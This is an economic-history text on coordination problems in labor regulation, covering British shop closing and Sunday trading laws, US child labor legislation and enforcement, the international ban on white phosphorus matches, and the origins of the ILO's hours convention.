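Neither shop assistants nor customers could vote on closing orders under the 1904 Act. Consumers have reason to be suspicious when a group of sellers agrees to restrict what it offers and has the law bind those who refuse. Closing orders still let shops compete on price, but not on convenience. Masterman blamed the long hours on a public that was "cruel only because it is careless." But some late shoppers had little choice. An opponent of the 1911 bill pointed out that many workers brought their wages home too late for Saturday shopping, and that families living in one room could not decently store Sunday's dinner overnight.

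Assistants might also lose their jobs because of the law. The same opponent knew shopkeepers who employed one assistant and said they would rather dismiss him and have their families do the work than submit to inspection.

An early closing law could let larger shops raise the costs of small rivals that depended on late trade. Lubbock answered this concern with the example of Newcastle, where shops already closed early and there were 766 grocers for 140,000 people, or one for every 183. This is weak evidence, because workers in Newcastle finished at six and could shop before closing time, while many in London could not. However, a House of Lords committee found in 1901 that small shopkeepers were as keen on legislation as the rest, according to Hansard (1904). Perhaps most small shopkeepers wanted earlier closing, but those who depended on evening trade could still have been numerous enough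 to block a two-thirds vote.

### Sunday trading

The *Shops Act 1950* kept the two-thirds rule for local closing orders and prohibited most Sunday trading in England and Wales. By the 1980s large home-improvement chains were opening on Sundays anyway, since the fines were small compared with a day's takings. Local councils had to prosecute, and some did little. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government tried to abolish the restrictions, but churches, the shop workers' union and many Conservative MPs opposed the bill, and the Commons defeated it by 14 votes. The stores kept defying the law, and several supermarket chains joined them before Christmas in 1991.

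Under a compromise Parliament reached in 1994, shops with more than 280 square meters of floor space may open for six consecutive hours on a Sunday, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and smaller shops may open at any time. An inspector can measure floor space more easily than he can judge whether food is hot. The rule also reserves the early and late hours for small shops, as many small shopkeepers had wanted in 1911, although large chains can open convenience stores below the limit. Mark Allatt, who campaigns to abolish the restrictions, cites record turnover when the government suspended them during the 2012 Olympics. But sales during the Games are weak evidence of whether people would spend more on an ordinary Sunday or only spread the same shopping over more hours.

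Poland, by contrast, began to close most shops on Sundays in 2018, under a law that the trade union Solidarity had promoted. The law exempts shops where the owner serves in person, much as the British bill of 1928 would have done. This suited Żabka, a chain of convenience stores run by franchisees. The law also exempted post offices, so other chains signed contracts to handle parcels and opened their supermarkets as post offices. From February 2022, parliament limited this exemption to shops that earned more than 40 percent of their revenue from postal services.

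### Shops without workers

German states set their own shop hours, but the federal constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest and "spiritual elevation." In the state of Hesse, the supermarket chain Tegut opened small automated shops where customers let themselves in and paid without meeting staff. In December 2023 the state's highest administrative court ruled that these shops must also close on Sundays, as Prakash (2024) reported in *A German law protecting Sundays is forcing a supermarket chain to close*. A Tegut manager called the ruling grotesque and compared the shops to walk-in vending machines.

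The court reasoned that Sunday rest protects the wider public, including people who live near a shop, as well as the shop's employees. According to the trade publication Taxi Times, the judges rejected Tegut's comparison with online shops because an online order disturbs nobody and is delivered on a working day. The service workers' union Verdi wanted a day free of shopping as well as work. Jan Büchel, an economist at the German Economic Institute, told Prakash that people should be able to use a technology that lets them shop without making others work. He also expected more Sunday competition to lower prices at kiosks and petrol stations.

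In July 2024, Hesse changed its law to let fully automated shops open all day on Sundays if they have no more than 120 square meters of sales space and sell only everyday goods (*Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Hessischen Ladenöffnungsgesetzes*, 2024). German courts do not accept a retailer's wish for sales, or people's ordinary wish to shop, as sufficient grounds for a Sunday exception (Hessischer Landtag, 2026). The notes to the bill therefore also presented the shops as places where older people could meet their neighbors.

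Under the new law, nobody may even restock the shelves of an automated shop on a Sunday. According to the notes, this means Sunday opening does not affect workers' rest, so automated shops may open for 24 hours, while kiosks, bakeries and florists may open for at most six. The exemption covers only shops that are permanently automated, so an owner who wants to trade all Sunday now has a reason to do without staff every day of the week.

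Bavaria passed a similar law in July 2025. Its government had argued, in a document of the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, that a limit of 150 square meters would make any advantage automated shops had over other shops negligible. The advantage might still matter to a staffed village shop of the same size. Sunday sales had accounted for up to 30 percent of the weekly total at Tegut's automated shops, partly because so few other shops were open.

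## How did the United States stop states competing on child labor?

Salford gave up its closing order because Manchester would not follow. American states had the same problem with child labor on a larger scale. Each state set its own minimum age for work, but their factories sold in one national market and the Constitution barred states from putting tariffs on one another's goods. Congress tried five times between 1916 and 1938 to set a national minimum, and only the fifth attempt lasted.

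| Measure | Legal power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keating-Owen Act, 1916 | Regulating trade between states | Supreme Court struck it down in 1918 |
| Child labor tax, 1919 | Taxation | Supreme Court struck it down in 1922 |
| Constitutional amendment, 1924 | Would have created a new power | Too few states ratified it |
| Industry codes, 1933 | Regulating trade, through the President | Supreme Court struck them down in 1935 |
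| Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | Regulating trade between states | Supreme Court upheld it in 1941 |

### States that would not go first

By 1900, 24 states had minimum ages for factory work, according to the economic historian Robert Whaples. The limit was around 14 in the Northeast and Upper Midwest, while most of the South had none. Seventeen more states passed limits by 1910, so states kept acting despite competition. But the limits stayed uneven, and in 1918 North Carolina still let children start factory work at 12.

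The main holdouts were Southern cotton mills, which competed with the older mills of New England. Around 1900 about a quarter of the Southern mills' workers were under 16. Wood, in *The End of Child Labor in Early 20th Century America*, describes firms moving to Southern states for their looser rules. Southern mill owners profited from having looser laws than their competitors, unlike the owners in the cotton town, who would all have earned more under a common rule. The Southern owners could also reasonably suspect Northern manufacturers of wanting to raise their costs.

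In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), federal lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court how one state's lack of child labor limits affected other states. Whenever a state considered limiting child labor, they said, manufacturers objected that they could not compete with a neighboring state that had no such limit. Legislatures had repealed, defeated or postponed laws for this reason alone. The lawyers thought the manufacturers were probably wrong that child labor was cheaper, but a legislature that believed them would still hold back from limiting it.

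A state might have been able to ban the sale of child-made goods within its borders. Such a ban would have done little for a Massachusetts mill that sold nine-tenths of its cloth in other states and abroad, where it would still have competed with Southern mills.

### Harmless cloth

Congress had no general power over working conditions, but it could regulate trade between states. The Keating-Owen Act therefore let factories employ children but restricted where those factories could sell their goods. A factory could not ship goods to another state or abroad if, in the 30 days before shipment, it had employed anyone under 14, or had employed 14- or 15-year-olds at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. The minimum age for mines was 16.

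The ban covered everything the factory made, so officials did not have to prove which goods children had worked on. But it covered only some types of workplace. Ross, in *Keating-Owen Act of 1916*, estimates that the ban ended or restricted work for about a quarter of a million children. The 1900 census had counted about 2 million working children, according to the US National Archives' *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act (1916)*, and many of them worked on farms, in shops or on the streets.

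David Clark, who edited a Southern textile trade paper, organized mill owners to challenge the law. They backed a father in Charlotte, North Carolina, who wanted his two sons, one under 14 and the other under 16, to keep their jobs in a cotton mill. The Court ruled for him by five votes to four. As ABA Journal's *June 3, 1918* points out, Justice William Day's opinion echoed the industry's argument. Day reasoned that Congress could keep lottery tickets or impure food out of interstate trade because transporting them helped cause the harm. Cloth was harmless, he argued, and the children had finished their work before anyone shipped it.

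Day also rejected the argument for a national minimum standard. Many local laws and conditions give one state an advantage over another, he wrote, and Congress had no "general authority to equalize such conditions." If Congress could shut out goods from states with weak child labor laws, it could also shut out goods from states that had no minimum wage for women, and state governments would lose control of their own affairs.

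Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied for the four dissenters that states could regulate their internal affairs as they liked, but had no right to send goods across a state line on their own terms. Congress had already put a prohibitive tax on margarine colored to look like butter, and the Court had refused to inquire into its motives. The legal dispute rested on a disagreement about where the harm happened. Day placed it in the mill. The government argued that trade spread it, because each shipment of cheaper cloth gave another state a reason to keep its own children at work. The government's economic reasoning seems right if child labor was cheaper or legislators thought it was. But Day correctly saw how far the argument could go, since Congress later used it to regulate wages and hours across the country.

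### A tax on one boy

Congress next tried its power to tax, which it had used in 1912 to end the manufacture of white phosphorus matches. A 1919 law taxed a factory or mine a tenth of its net profits for the year if it knowingly broke much the same age and hour limits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.* (1922) concerned a North Carolina furniture maker that had employed one boy under 14. The tax collector demanded $6,312.79.

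Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that the tax was a penalty. A firm owed the same amount whether it employed 500 children for a year or one child for a day. It owed nothing if it did not know the child's age, and taxes do not normally depend on what the taxpayer knew. The law also sent in inspectors from the Labor Department, whose job was to protect workers, not collect revenue. Only one justice dissented. Holmes, who had voted to uphold the earlier Act, joined the majority.

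The flat charge was also a crude deterrent. If the furniture maker had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected tax was about $631, probably enough to make hiring a single boy unprofitable. But a firm that already employed one child could hire fifty more at no extra tax. The British Act of 1833 had a similar weakness, because it often allowed only one fine for many offences.

### An amendment and 700 codes

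In June 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have let it limit or prohibit work by anyone under 18. Ratification required 36 of the 48 states, so any 13 could block it. Manufacturers, farm groups and many Catholic leaders campaigned against the amendment, and some opponents feared that federal officials would interfere with chores on family farms. Arkansas ratified it that month, but most of the South refused, and by 1937 only 28 states had ratified it. States that wanted protection from competition based on child labor needed the consent of some states that benefited from it.

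The Depression briefly changed the industry's interests. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade groups draft "codes of fair competition," which became law once the President approved them. *Child Labor* (1933), a bulletin of the federal Children's Bureau, counted about 50 approved codes by November 10 that year, many of which set minimum ages. The number of codes eventually passed 700, according to Justia's *Congressional Regulation of Production and Industrial Relations*.

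The first code covered cotton textiles and set a minimum age of 16, two years above the limit that Southern mill owners had fought in 1918. By then, mills had too few orders and plenty of unemployed adults to hire. The code also limited how many hours a week machines could run, which helped owners restrict output and hold up prices. Marvel's explanation of the British Act of 1833 fits this episode rather well.

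In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the system in a case about the poultry code. It held that Congress had given the President too much lawmaking power, and that the code regulated local sales that were not part of interstate trade. The codes, including their minimum ages, lost their legal force.

### The law that held

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a general minimum working age of 16, and 18 for hazardous jobs. Children of 14 and 15 could do some work outside mining and manufacturing if it did not interfere with school. The Act also introduced a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and overtime pay after 44 hours a week. Congress again relied on its power over interstate trade, and reused the 30-day rule from the child labor law that the Court had struck down twenty years earlier.

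The test case, *United States v. Darby* (1941), concerned the wages and hours of lumber workers in Georgia. The government argued that "no State, acting alone," could set standards much higher than those of its competitors. This time the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Congress could act against such competition, and it overruled *Hammer*. It held that Congress could bar any goods from interstate trade, whatever its motive, unless another part of the Constitution forbade it.

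The Court also let Congress regulate production itself. A sawmill often does not know when it cuts a board whether the buyer will be in Georgia or Ohio, so a rule that covered only boards bound for other states would be nearly impossible to apply. Congress could regulate small producers too, because many of them together could greatly affect the market.

No justice dissented. The Court was interpreting the same constitutional wording as in 1918, but with different judges. President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed most of them, and the last member of the *Hammer* majority had retired days before.

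### Hot goods

The 30-day rule, known as the hot goods rule, still bars producers and dealers from shipping goods across state lines if the goods left a workplace within 30 days after it employed children illegally. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #80* (2014) explains that a court order can stop anyone holding the goods from shipping them, even someone who never employed a child.

Suppose a poultry plant ships $2 million of chicken a month and saves $1,000 by employing two 15-year-olds on the night shift. A fine might cost it several thousand dollars, but a hot goods order could hold up a month's sales, and even a short delay is expensive because fresh chicken soon spoils. The plant's customers could also be left with meat they aren't allowed to resell, so they have a reason to ask about its workers before buying.

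However, the rule exempts a buyer who relied in good faith on the seller's written assurance that the goods were lawfully made (text reproduced in J. J. Keller, 2022). Congressional negotiators explained in 1949 that this placed "an affirmative duty" on the buyer to make sure of it (quoted by FindLaw). In practice, a buyer may do no more than collect a signature, which costs much less than visiting a plant at night.

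When a court applies the rule, employers can lose far more than they pay in fines. In a 2024 settlement with the Department of Labor, the owners of a group of California poultry processors had to give up $1 million in profits on tainted goods, nearly six times their $171,919 in child labor fines. Investigators had found 14-year-olds using deboning knives. But judges do not always agree to an order. *Federal Court Denies DOL Hot Goods Injunction Over Child Labor Allegations*, by the employers' law firm Littler, describes a case in which a court refused one, although investigators said they had found several minors at a poultry plant.

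### Did the laws reduce child labor?

The share of American children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by more than 75 percent between 1880 and 1930, before the Fair Labor Standards Act existed. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, Moehling (1999) tested whether the states' own minimum ages caused the decline. Child labor was falling almost everywhere, so a drop after a state passed a law would not show that the law caused it. She therefore used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to compare 13-year-olds, whom a minimum age of 14 kept out of factories, with 14-year-olds, whom it did not. She made this comparison before and after the laws, in states with and without them.

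For example, suppose that in states that passed a law, employment fell by 6 percentage points among 13-year-olds and 4 among 14-year-olds, a difference of 2 points. If the difference was 1 point in states without a law, the law's estimated effect is the remaining 1 point. Moehling found that the effects were small and concluded that the laws contributed little to the long decline in child labor.

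Other economic historians explain the decline by new machinery, rising wages, greater demand for skilled workers and a growing supply of immigrant adults. Much of the decline was in farming, which the factory laws did not cover. On this view, legislators banned child labor once employers had less use for it, much as Nardinelli argued for Britain. This might also help explain why cotton mills could accept a minimum age of 16 in 1933.

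But Moehling's result may partly reflect poor enforcement and the period she studied. Parents and employers lied about children's ages, and between 1910 and 1930 underage work was significantly less common in states that also required birth registration. Her method would also miss some of a law's effect if cautious employers stopped hiring 14-year-olds along with 13-year-olds.

Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used complete census records up to 1930 instead of samples and found that child labor and compulsory schooling laws had large effects, especially in big cities and among the children of immigrants. In another version of the study, they report little effect on Black children and none in rural areas. The laws probably reduced child labor where inspectors and schools could reach children, at least after 1910, but they are much less likely to have caused most of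 the national decline.

### State rollbacks and federal fines

The 1938 Act sets minimum standards, and states may set stricter ones. Mast (2026) reports in *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* that many states strengthened their laws in 2023 and 2024 after journalists exposed widespread violations, but that legislators elsewhere have kept weakening theirs. If a state allows longer hours for 14-year-olds than federal law does, most employers must still obey the federal limit. But federal law does not limit the hours of 16- and 17-year-olds, so states can still compete on those hours. In 2025, a Florida bill to remove the state's limits for that age group failed.

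About 2.8 million children work in the United States, according to *As Violations of Child Labor Laws Climb, What More Can Be Done* (2026), a post by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's full report, *Child Labor* (2026), finds that violations have generally risen since 2015 and that most involved children working longer or later than the law allows. *Child Labor Violations Are on the Rise* (Goodman, 2026) reports a 54 percent increase in violations between 2016 and 2025.

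In the 2025 fiscal year, the Labor Department closed 976 child labor cases involving more than 5,200 children and imposed $37.2 million in fines, according to Legis1, which cites the Congressional Research Service. The fines averaged about $7,000 per child. Fines have risen partly because the department began fining employers for each violation instead of each child in late 2023, as HR Dive reported. An employer can now be fined twice if a child works too late and also uses a dangerous machine.

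Employers can face higher fines without being more likely to be caught. Bloomberg Law's *Wage-Hour Penalties Surge by Millions as DOL Closes Fewer Cases* (2026) found that back pay and penalties under wage, overtime and child labor rules combined rose by 33 percent in fiscal 2025, to nearly $318 million, while the Labor Department completed fewer enforcement actions. GAO found that the department's cooperation with other agencies on child labor declined after 2024. The maximum fines will not rise with inflation in 2026, because a lapse in federal funding interrupted the collection of price data. They remain at $16,035 for an ordinary violation and $72,876 for one that causes death or serious injury.

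## Why did the ban on white phosphorus matches succeed?

When Congress taxed child labor in 1919, it was copying its successful 1912 tax on white phosphorus matches, which was so high that nobody could sell the matches at a profit. By 1912, Britain and several other European countries had agreed to ban the matches under a treaty signed in Berne, Switzerland, in 1906. Many countries that first stayed out, including Japan, joined in the 1920s.

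White phosphorus matches would light on any rough surface, but the phosphorus gave some of the workers who made them a disease called phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw." Workers breathed in the fumes and carried particles to their mouths on their fingers. Their gums swelled, their teeth fell out and their jawbones slowly decayed, and surgeons sometimes had to remove the whole jaw. John Andrews, an economist who investigated American match factories for the US Bureau of Labor (1910), cites a London factory doctor who knew of 51 cases, nine of them fatal. Fewer than one in a hundred British match workers developed the disease, compared with two or three in a hundred in France. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) reports that researchers still do not know exactly how phosphorus destroyed the bone.

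European governments first tried to make the work safer by requiring ventilation, washrooms, mouthwash and regular medical examinations. Workers kept falling ill, and inspectors struggled to find the cases. In Germany, manufacturers, doctors and patients concealed the disease, and one inspector said officials discovered it only by chance. In Britain, Devlin notes, the match company Bryant and May failed to report 17 cases and paid just £25 9s in fines and costs.

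A ban was easier to check than rules that required an inspector to know whether workers had washed their hands before lunch or why one of them had stopped coming to work. Under the British *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908*, an inspector could take a sample of a factory's match paste at any time and have it analyzed. The fixed working day of 1850 had similarly made compliance easier for factory inspectors to check.

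### A substitute for white phosphorus

Safety matches already existed. They used red phosphorus, which is harmless when pure, but the matches lit only when struck on the box. Customers in most countries still wanted matches that would strike anywhere, and the Belgian government offered 50,000 francs to anyone who could make one without white phosphorus.

The solution came from France, where the state had a monopoly on matches. Private manufacturers could often leave sick workers to bear the cost of the disease, but the French government had to compensate its workers. These payments reduced its profits, so it had a reason to look for a substitute. Two researchers, Sévène and Cahen, found that phosphorus sesquisulphide could do almost everything white phosphorus did without poisoning anyone. France stopped using white phosphorus in 1897.

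The Diamond Match Company, the largest American manufacturer, acquired the rights to the French process in the United States and Britain. Around 1905, one American company put thousands of boxes of nonpoisonous matches on sale but soon gave them up. Its president said they cost less than 5 percent more to make. A box of 500 to 1,000 matches typically sold for about five cents, so the difference was at most a quarter of a cent per box. Most customers had never heard of the disease and had no reason to pay even that. A superintendent at the factory regretted the decision and said it had been a great satisfaction to work "without a lot of poison around." Andrews concluded in the Bureau of Labor report that many manufacturers would gladly switch, but that competition was too strong for any of them to switch alone.

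### An agreement without Japan

In 1905 the Swiss government invited European states to a conference at Berne, at the request of the International Association for Labor Legislation, a private body of reformers. The delegates drafted a ban on white phosphorus in matches. But as an MP told the Commons (Hansard, 1905), they made it conditional on the assent of every state represented and of Japan, which had not attended.

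European manufacturers had reason to worry about Japanese competition. By 1908 Japan had 209 match factories with about 30,000 workers. Japanese manufacturers dominated the Chinese market, shared the Indian market with Sweden, and had taken most of the Norwegian exporters' trade in the East Indies. Leading manufacturers in Austria-Hungary said they wanted to give up white phosphorus but could not afford to while the Japanese still used it.

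The condition gave Japan and every state at the conference a veto. When diplomats met again in September 1906, Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a convention that left the condition out. Six other governments refused to sign. Belgium's ministers explained in *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de internationale Overeenkomst* (1907), a memorandum to the Belgian parliament, that Japan and some of the states at the 1905 conference had not accepted the ban. They listed Austria, Hungary, Spain, Britain, Portugal and Sweden as also staying out, counting the two halves of Austria-Hungary separately.

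According to the text in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), the convention required each member to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Each member had to enforce the ban itself and send the others its laws and any reports on how it applied them. The signatories had until the end of 1908 to ratify, and the convention would take effect three years later. States that joined later had five years to prepare. Members could not leave in the first five years, and colonies were exempt unless their home government chose to include them. The convention created no inspectorate and set no penalty for members that violated it.

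The convention's strongest protection for manufacturers was its import ban. A German factory that gave up white phosphorus would not have to compete in Germany with cheaper poisonous matches from Sweden or Japan. It would still face that competition in China or India, so the convention offered less to countries that exported a large share of their matches. Luxembourg, by contrast, had no match industry and gave up nothing by signing.

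### Britain's reversal

Britain had instructed its delegates to abstain in 1905 and not to sign in 1906. In a Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1907), the Earl of Lytton complained that the government had offered to join only if every other country that exported the matches did so. He said the government knew this was impossible because the US Constitution prevented the federal government from making such an agreement for the states. Earl Beauchamp replied for the government that Britain had adopted special safety rules in 1900 instead of a ban, and that they were working. Only five people had fallen ill in the first five years, although two had died. He also said Britain was following the example of Sweden, Belgium, Austria-Hungary, Japan and others, a defense that each of those countries could also make by citing Britain.

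British manufacturers also faced competitors in Norway and Sweden, which prohibited the sale of white phosphorus matches but not their manufacture for export. Gladstone, the Home Secretary, confirmed this in March 1908 (Hansard). When the Swedish parliament considered a wider ban in 1897, opponents in the upper house argued that there was no effective substitute yet, and that a ban without an international agreement would cripple the export trade. Seventeen Swedish match workers developed necrosis between 1902 and 1906, although fewer than a tenth of the industry's workers made white phosphorus matches.

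One MP asked Gladstone to consider a tariff on foreign matches and got no answer. Another asked whether British manufacturers were ready to do without white phosphorus. Gladstone did not think they were, but said the government was talking to them.

The government had planned to tighten the safety rules, but found that this would be expensive for the trade. On December 1, 1908, Gladstone told the Commons that ten firms still used white phosphorus and that all five cases of the previous five years had occurred at one of them (Hansard). He said that keeping cases this low had already required elaborate and costly regulation, and that the firms would need still stricter rules if they went on using it. Manufacturers therefore faced new costs even without a ban, and had to compare the cost of the substitute with the cost of more fans, dentists and inspections.

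The manufacturers told the Home Office that they would all accept a ban if Parliament also banned imports. Beauchamp told the Lords in December 1908 that Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes (a gross is 144) in 1907 (Hansard). About 6 million gross were safety matches, and most of the other 4 million probably contained white phosphorus. The import ban could therefore keep out up to 576 million competing foreign boxes a year.

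The patents were harder to deal with. Gladstone told the Commons that the government could not shut out foreign matches if this gave "undue advantage to two or three manufacturers" who held the rights to substitutes. Hansard records that the patent holders then agreed to license their existing processes to the other firms for a nominal sum, and any future ones for not much more. The Act also let any match manufacturer ask the Board of Trade, a government department, to order a license on terms the Board thought just, but only for processes already patented when the Act passed.

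The Earl of Ronaldshay, an MP, still feared that the manufacturers would form a trust and raise prices. He also wanted to give shopkeepers another year to sell their stock, citing a Peterborough grocer who had enough matches for three years, but the Commons refused. The Act became law on December 21, 1908, and Britain joined the convention a week later. Manufacturers had until January 1910 to comply, and retailers until January 1911.

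Britain never got the universal agreement it had asked for. Sweden, Japan and the United States were still outside the convention, but the import ban protected British firms in their home market without these countries' consent. It did not protect exporters. According to Devlin, the fear of losing foreign trade had been the main objection to a ban in 1899. That fear may have mattered less by 1908 because the substitute cost so little.

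### The American tax

American manufacturers had no equivalent of the Home Office to negotiate with. Nearly everyone concerned came to support a ban, but no state wanted to act first in case its match factories left (Moss 1994, *Kindling a Flame under Federalism*). Moss calls this "degenerative competition," which had also held back state child labor laws.

The campaign for a national law came from the American Association for Labor Legislation, a group of reform-minded economists whose secretary was Andrews. He and the government's agents studied 15 of the country's 16 match factories. About 65 percent of the workers were exposed to phosphorus, including 95 percent of the women. Manufacturers had claimed that serious cases no longer occurred, but Andrews found 82 by visiting the homes of workers from just three factories. Diamond had denied that its workers were getting the disease. One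 of the association's leaders later wrote that the company began to cooperate only after the reformers documented cases that its dentist had apparently overlooked to keep his job.

In June 1910 John Esch, a congressman from Wisconsin, introduced a bill that the association had drafted. It relied on the taxing power, which Congress had already used against colored margarine. But Diamond controlled the patent on the best substitute for white phosphorus, so a tax would force its rivals to buy licenses from it. The company offered them terms, and most of the resistance in Congress came to focus on the patent. A representative of the independent manufacturers was asked at a hearing whether they had accepted Diamond's terms as a sound business proposition or because they felt compelled to, and he said they had done so "through fear of impending legislation."

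Diamond improved its terms in December 1910 and then handed the patent to a group of trustees. The trustees asked President William Howard Taft to call on the company to abandon it. Taft did so, and early in 1911 the patent office canceled the patent, leaving every American manufacturer free to use sesquisulphide.

The bill still took another year to pass. It became law on April 9, 1912, and set a tax of two cents per hundred matches, or at least ten cents on a box that sold for about five. The Act also banned imports and exports. According to *White Phosphorus Matches*, a chapter of a compilation of federal tax law, anyone who still wanted to make the matches had to register, post a bond, keep books and put a tax stamp on each package. American factories had stopped making them by July 1913. The Supreme Court later rejected the child labor tax as a disguised penalty, and a manufacturer might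 have challenged the match tax on the same grounds. But match companies had little to gain from a lawsuit, because a substitute was free to use and no rivals were using the cheaper white phosphorus.

### Did the largest firms want the ban for themselves?

Diamond supported the law, which it could have used to raise its rivals' costs if the patent office had not canceled its patent on sesquisulphide. Suppose a box of matches costs 4 cents to make with white phosphorus and 4.2 cents with sesquisulphide. If Congress had banned white phosphorus while Diamond held the patent, Diamond could have charged other firms a royalty of 0.3 cents a box. Their costs would have risen to 4.5 cents and Diamond's only to 4.2, and Diamond would also have collected the royalties. With the patent canceled, every firm's cost would be 4.2 cents.

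This makes it hard to explain the final law as a scheme to burden competitors, though it is weaker evidence of what Diamond wanted at the start. The company gave up its advantage in stages, while Congress was questioning it and the President was asking it to go further. It may also have kept some benefits, such as greater experience with the new process. Shutting out imports was worth little to any American firm, because imports in 1908 were about $220,000, while the country made more than $5 million worth of matches a year. Moss concludes that business leaders were important to the campaign but depended on the reformers to start it and carry it through.

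The suspicion has a better basis in Britain. Lytton told the Lords in 1907 that Bryant and May could already make every kind of match without white phosphorus, so a ban would have cost it little while forcing other firms to change. All British manufacturers also stood to gain from the loss of foreign competition, which was much greater in Britain than in the United States. But cheap licenses kept the burden on the slower firms small, and those firms had also asked for the import ban. Foreign producers probably lost most, along with British customers if prices rose.

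### How long the holdouts lasted

The convention took effect on January 1, 1912, for six of the seven original signatories. Italy ratified late and was not bound until 1915. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* lists when other states joined.

| State | Joined | Bound from | Earlier position |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Norway | 1914 | 1919 | Banned sale at home, allowed export |
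| India | 1919 | 1924 | Bought Japanese and Swedish matches |
| Sweden | 1920 | 1925 | Banned sale at home, allowed export |
| Japan | 1921 | 1926 | Leading exporter to Asia |
| Belgium | 1922 | 1927 | Waited for Japan and other states |
| China | 1923 | 1928 | Main market for Japanese matches |
| Hungary | 1925 | 1930 | Exported to southeastern Europe |

Japan joined 15 years after the first signatures and was not bound for another five. The United States never joined, although its tax had the same effect. However, the dates when states joined are a poor guide to whether their factories used white phosphorus. Only two of Belgium's 11 match factories still used it in 1906, and a state could join and then enforce the ban badly.

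Like the holdout in the cotton town, a match exporter that stayed outside the convention could gain in markets that remained open, but it lost a market whenever another customer country joined. The order in which Asian states joined is consistent with this pressure, since Japan joined less than two years after India, one of its main customers. But the ILO had also urged all its members to join in 1919. By March 1924, 13 countries had done so, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924), and it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the ILO and how much to the loss of markets. Japanese manufacturers also had some evidence that they could afford to change, because Chinese customers had shown during a 1908 boycott of Japanese matches that they would buy nonpoisonous ones.

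### Could a ban have worked under worse conditions?

The ban had several advantages in Britain and the United States, but other countries succeeded with fewer. Denmark banned white phosphorus matches in 1874, without a treaty and long before the French discovery. Danish officials had found a disproportionate number of cases of the disease in a factory that followed all the safety rules. They reasoned that manufacturers would find more rules burdensome but could make safety matches in the same buildings. They also hoped to prevent fires, having traced 291 of 5,041 fires over ten years to strike-anywhere matches. Denmark banned imports of the poisonous matches too, Danes got used to striking matches on the box, and no one reported a case of the disease in the next 35 years.

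Switzerland tried a similar ban in 1881. It also banned imports, which could protect its manufacturers from foreign competitors, and its factories were no harder to inspect. But the public complained about the quality of the new matches, and the government repealed the law in 1882. Manufacturers went back to white phosphorus, and Switzerland did not ban it again until 1898, when sesquisulphide was available as a substitute.

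Having few producers probably helped more with the patents than with enforcement. The ten British firms that used white phosphorus could agree on license terms with the patent holders within months, which would have been much harder for hundreds of small workshops. But safety rules worked worst in small workshops. In Austria many families made matches at home, and most cases of phosphorus poisoning went unrecorded although the law required reporting. Ludwig Teleky, who studied the Austrian industry in 1907, thought that for this reason only a complete ban would help.

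Russia had far more match factories than Britain or the United States and did not sign the convention, but it had raised the tax on white phosphorus matches in 1892. By 1906, according to figures in the Bureau of Labor report, 93 of its 102 factories had stopped using white phosphorus, and only one used it exclusively.

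## Why was the ILO founded, and why did its hours treaty stall?

The reformers who brought governments together over phosphorus matches also wanted them to agree on the length of the working day. This was much harder because shorter hours affected every factory in a country, while a match factory could replace one ingredient at little cost. The treaties that ended the First World War created the ILO, and its first convention limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 a week. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States never ratified it, and France and Italy ratified it only on condition that their rivals joined. Yet by 1929 the average week in most industrial countries was close to 48 hours.

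### The argument from foreign competition

Mill explained why one workman could not shorten his day alone, and others made the same point about countries. In 1818 Robert Owen, a mill owner and socialist, asked the diplomats at a congress in Aix-la-Chapelle to limit working hours across Europe, but they took him for an eccentric. Between 1838 and 1859, Daniel Legrand, an industrialist from Alsace, sent memorandums to France, England, Russia, Switzerland and other countries calling for national and international laws to protect workers, according to 1914-1918-online's encyclopedia article *International Labour Organization* (2020).

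In February 1890 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, told his ambassadors to invite the other European powers to a conference in Berlin on working conditions. In his instructions, which Moss quotes, he argued that no country could do much for its workers without weakening its power to compete, and that reforms therefore needed "a basis adopted in common in all countries concerned."

This argument supports a treaty, but it can also be an excuse for doing nothing, because a politician can safely support a reform that depends on every rival adopting it too. Bismarck disliked the young emperor's plans for labor protection, which had led to the conference. Germany had also done more alone than his argument implied was possible, having introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age in the 1880s, partly at employers' expense.

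Competition blocks some reforms more than others. American states that feared losing their factories held back from unemployment and health insurance, but Moss notes that forty of them introduced accident insurance between 1911 and 1920. Injured workers could already sue their employers, so the insurance largely replaced a cost that firms faced in every state. A shorter working day was a new cost, at least if output fell with hours, so the argument about competition applied more strongly to it.

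The Berlin conference produced only resolutions. In 1900 reformers founded the International Association for Labor Legislation, which opened a permanent office in Basel the next year. It secured two treaties in 1906, one on matches and one on women's night work. Twenty-three governments had sent delegates to its office by the end of 1918.

### Why governments acted in 1919

The argument from competition was generations old by 1919, so it can't explain why governments acted on it then. During the war, they had depended on workers to keep arms factories running. Labor representatives had met in Leeds in 1916, Stockholm in 1917 and Berne in 1918, and demanded regulated hours, social security and the right to organize. The Bolsheviks had also taken power in Russia.

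The peace conference appointed a labor commission of fifteen members, chaired by the American union leader Samuel Gompers. It finished in under two months, on March 24, 1919. The revolutions in Russia and Germany are a more likely explanation for this speed than the attempts to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria, which 1914-1918-online gives as one reason. Hungary's communists took power only three days before the commission finished, and Bavaria's soviet republic followed in April.

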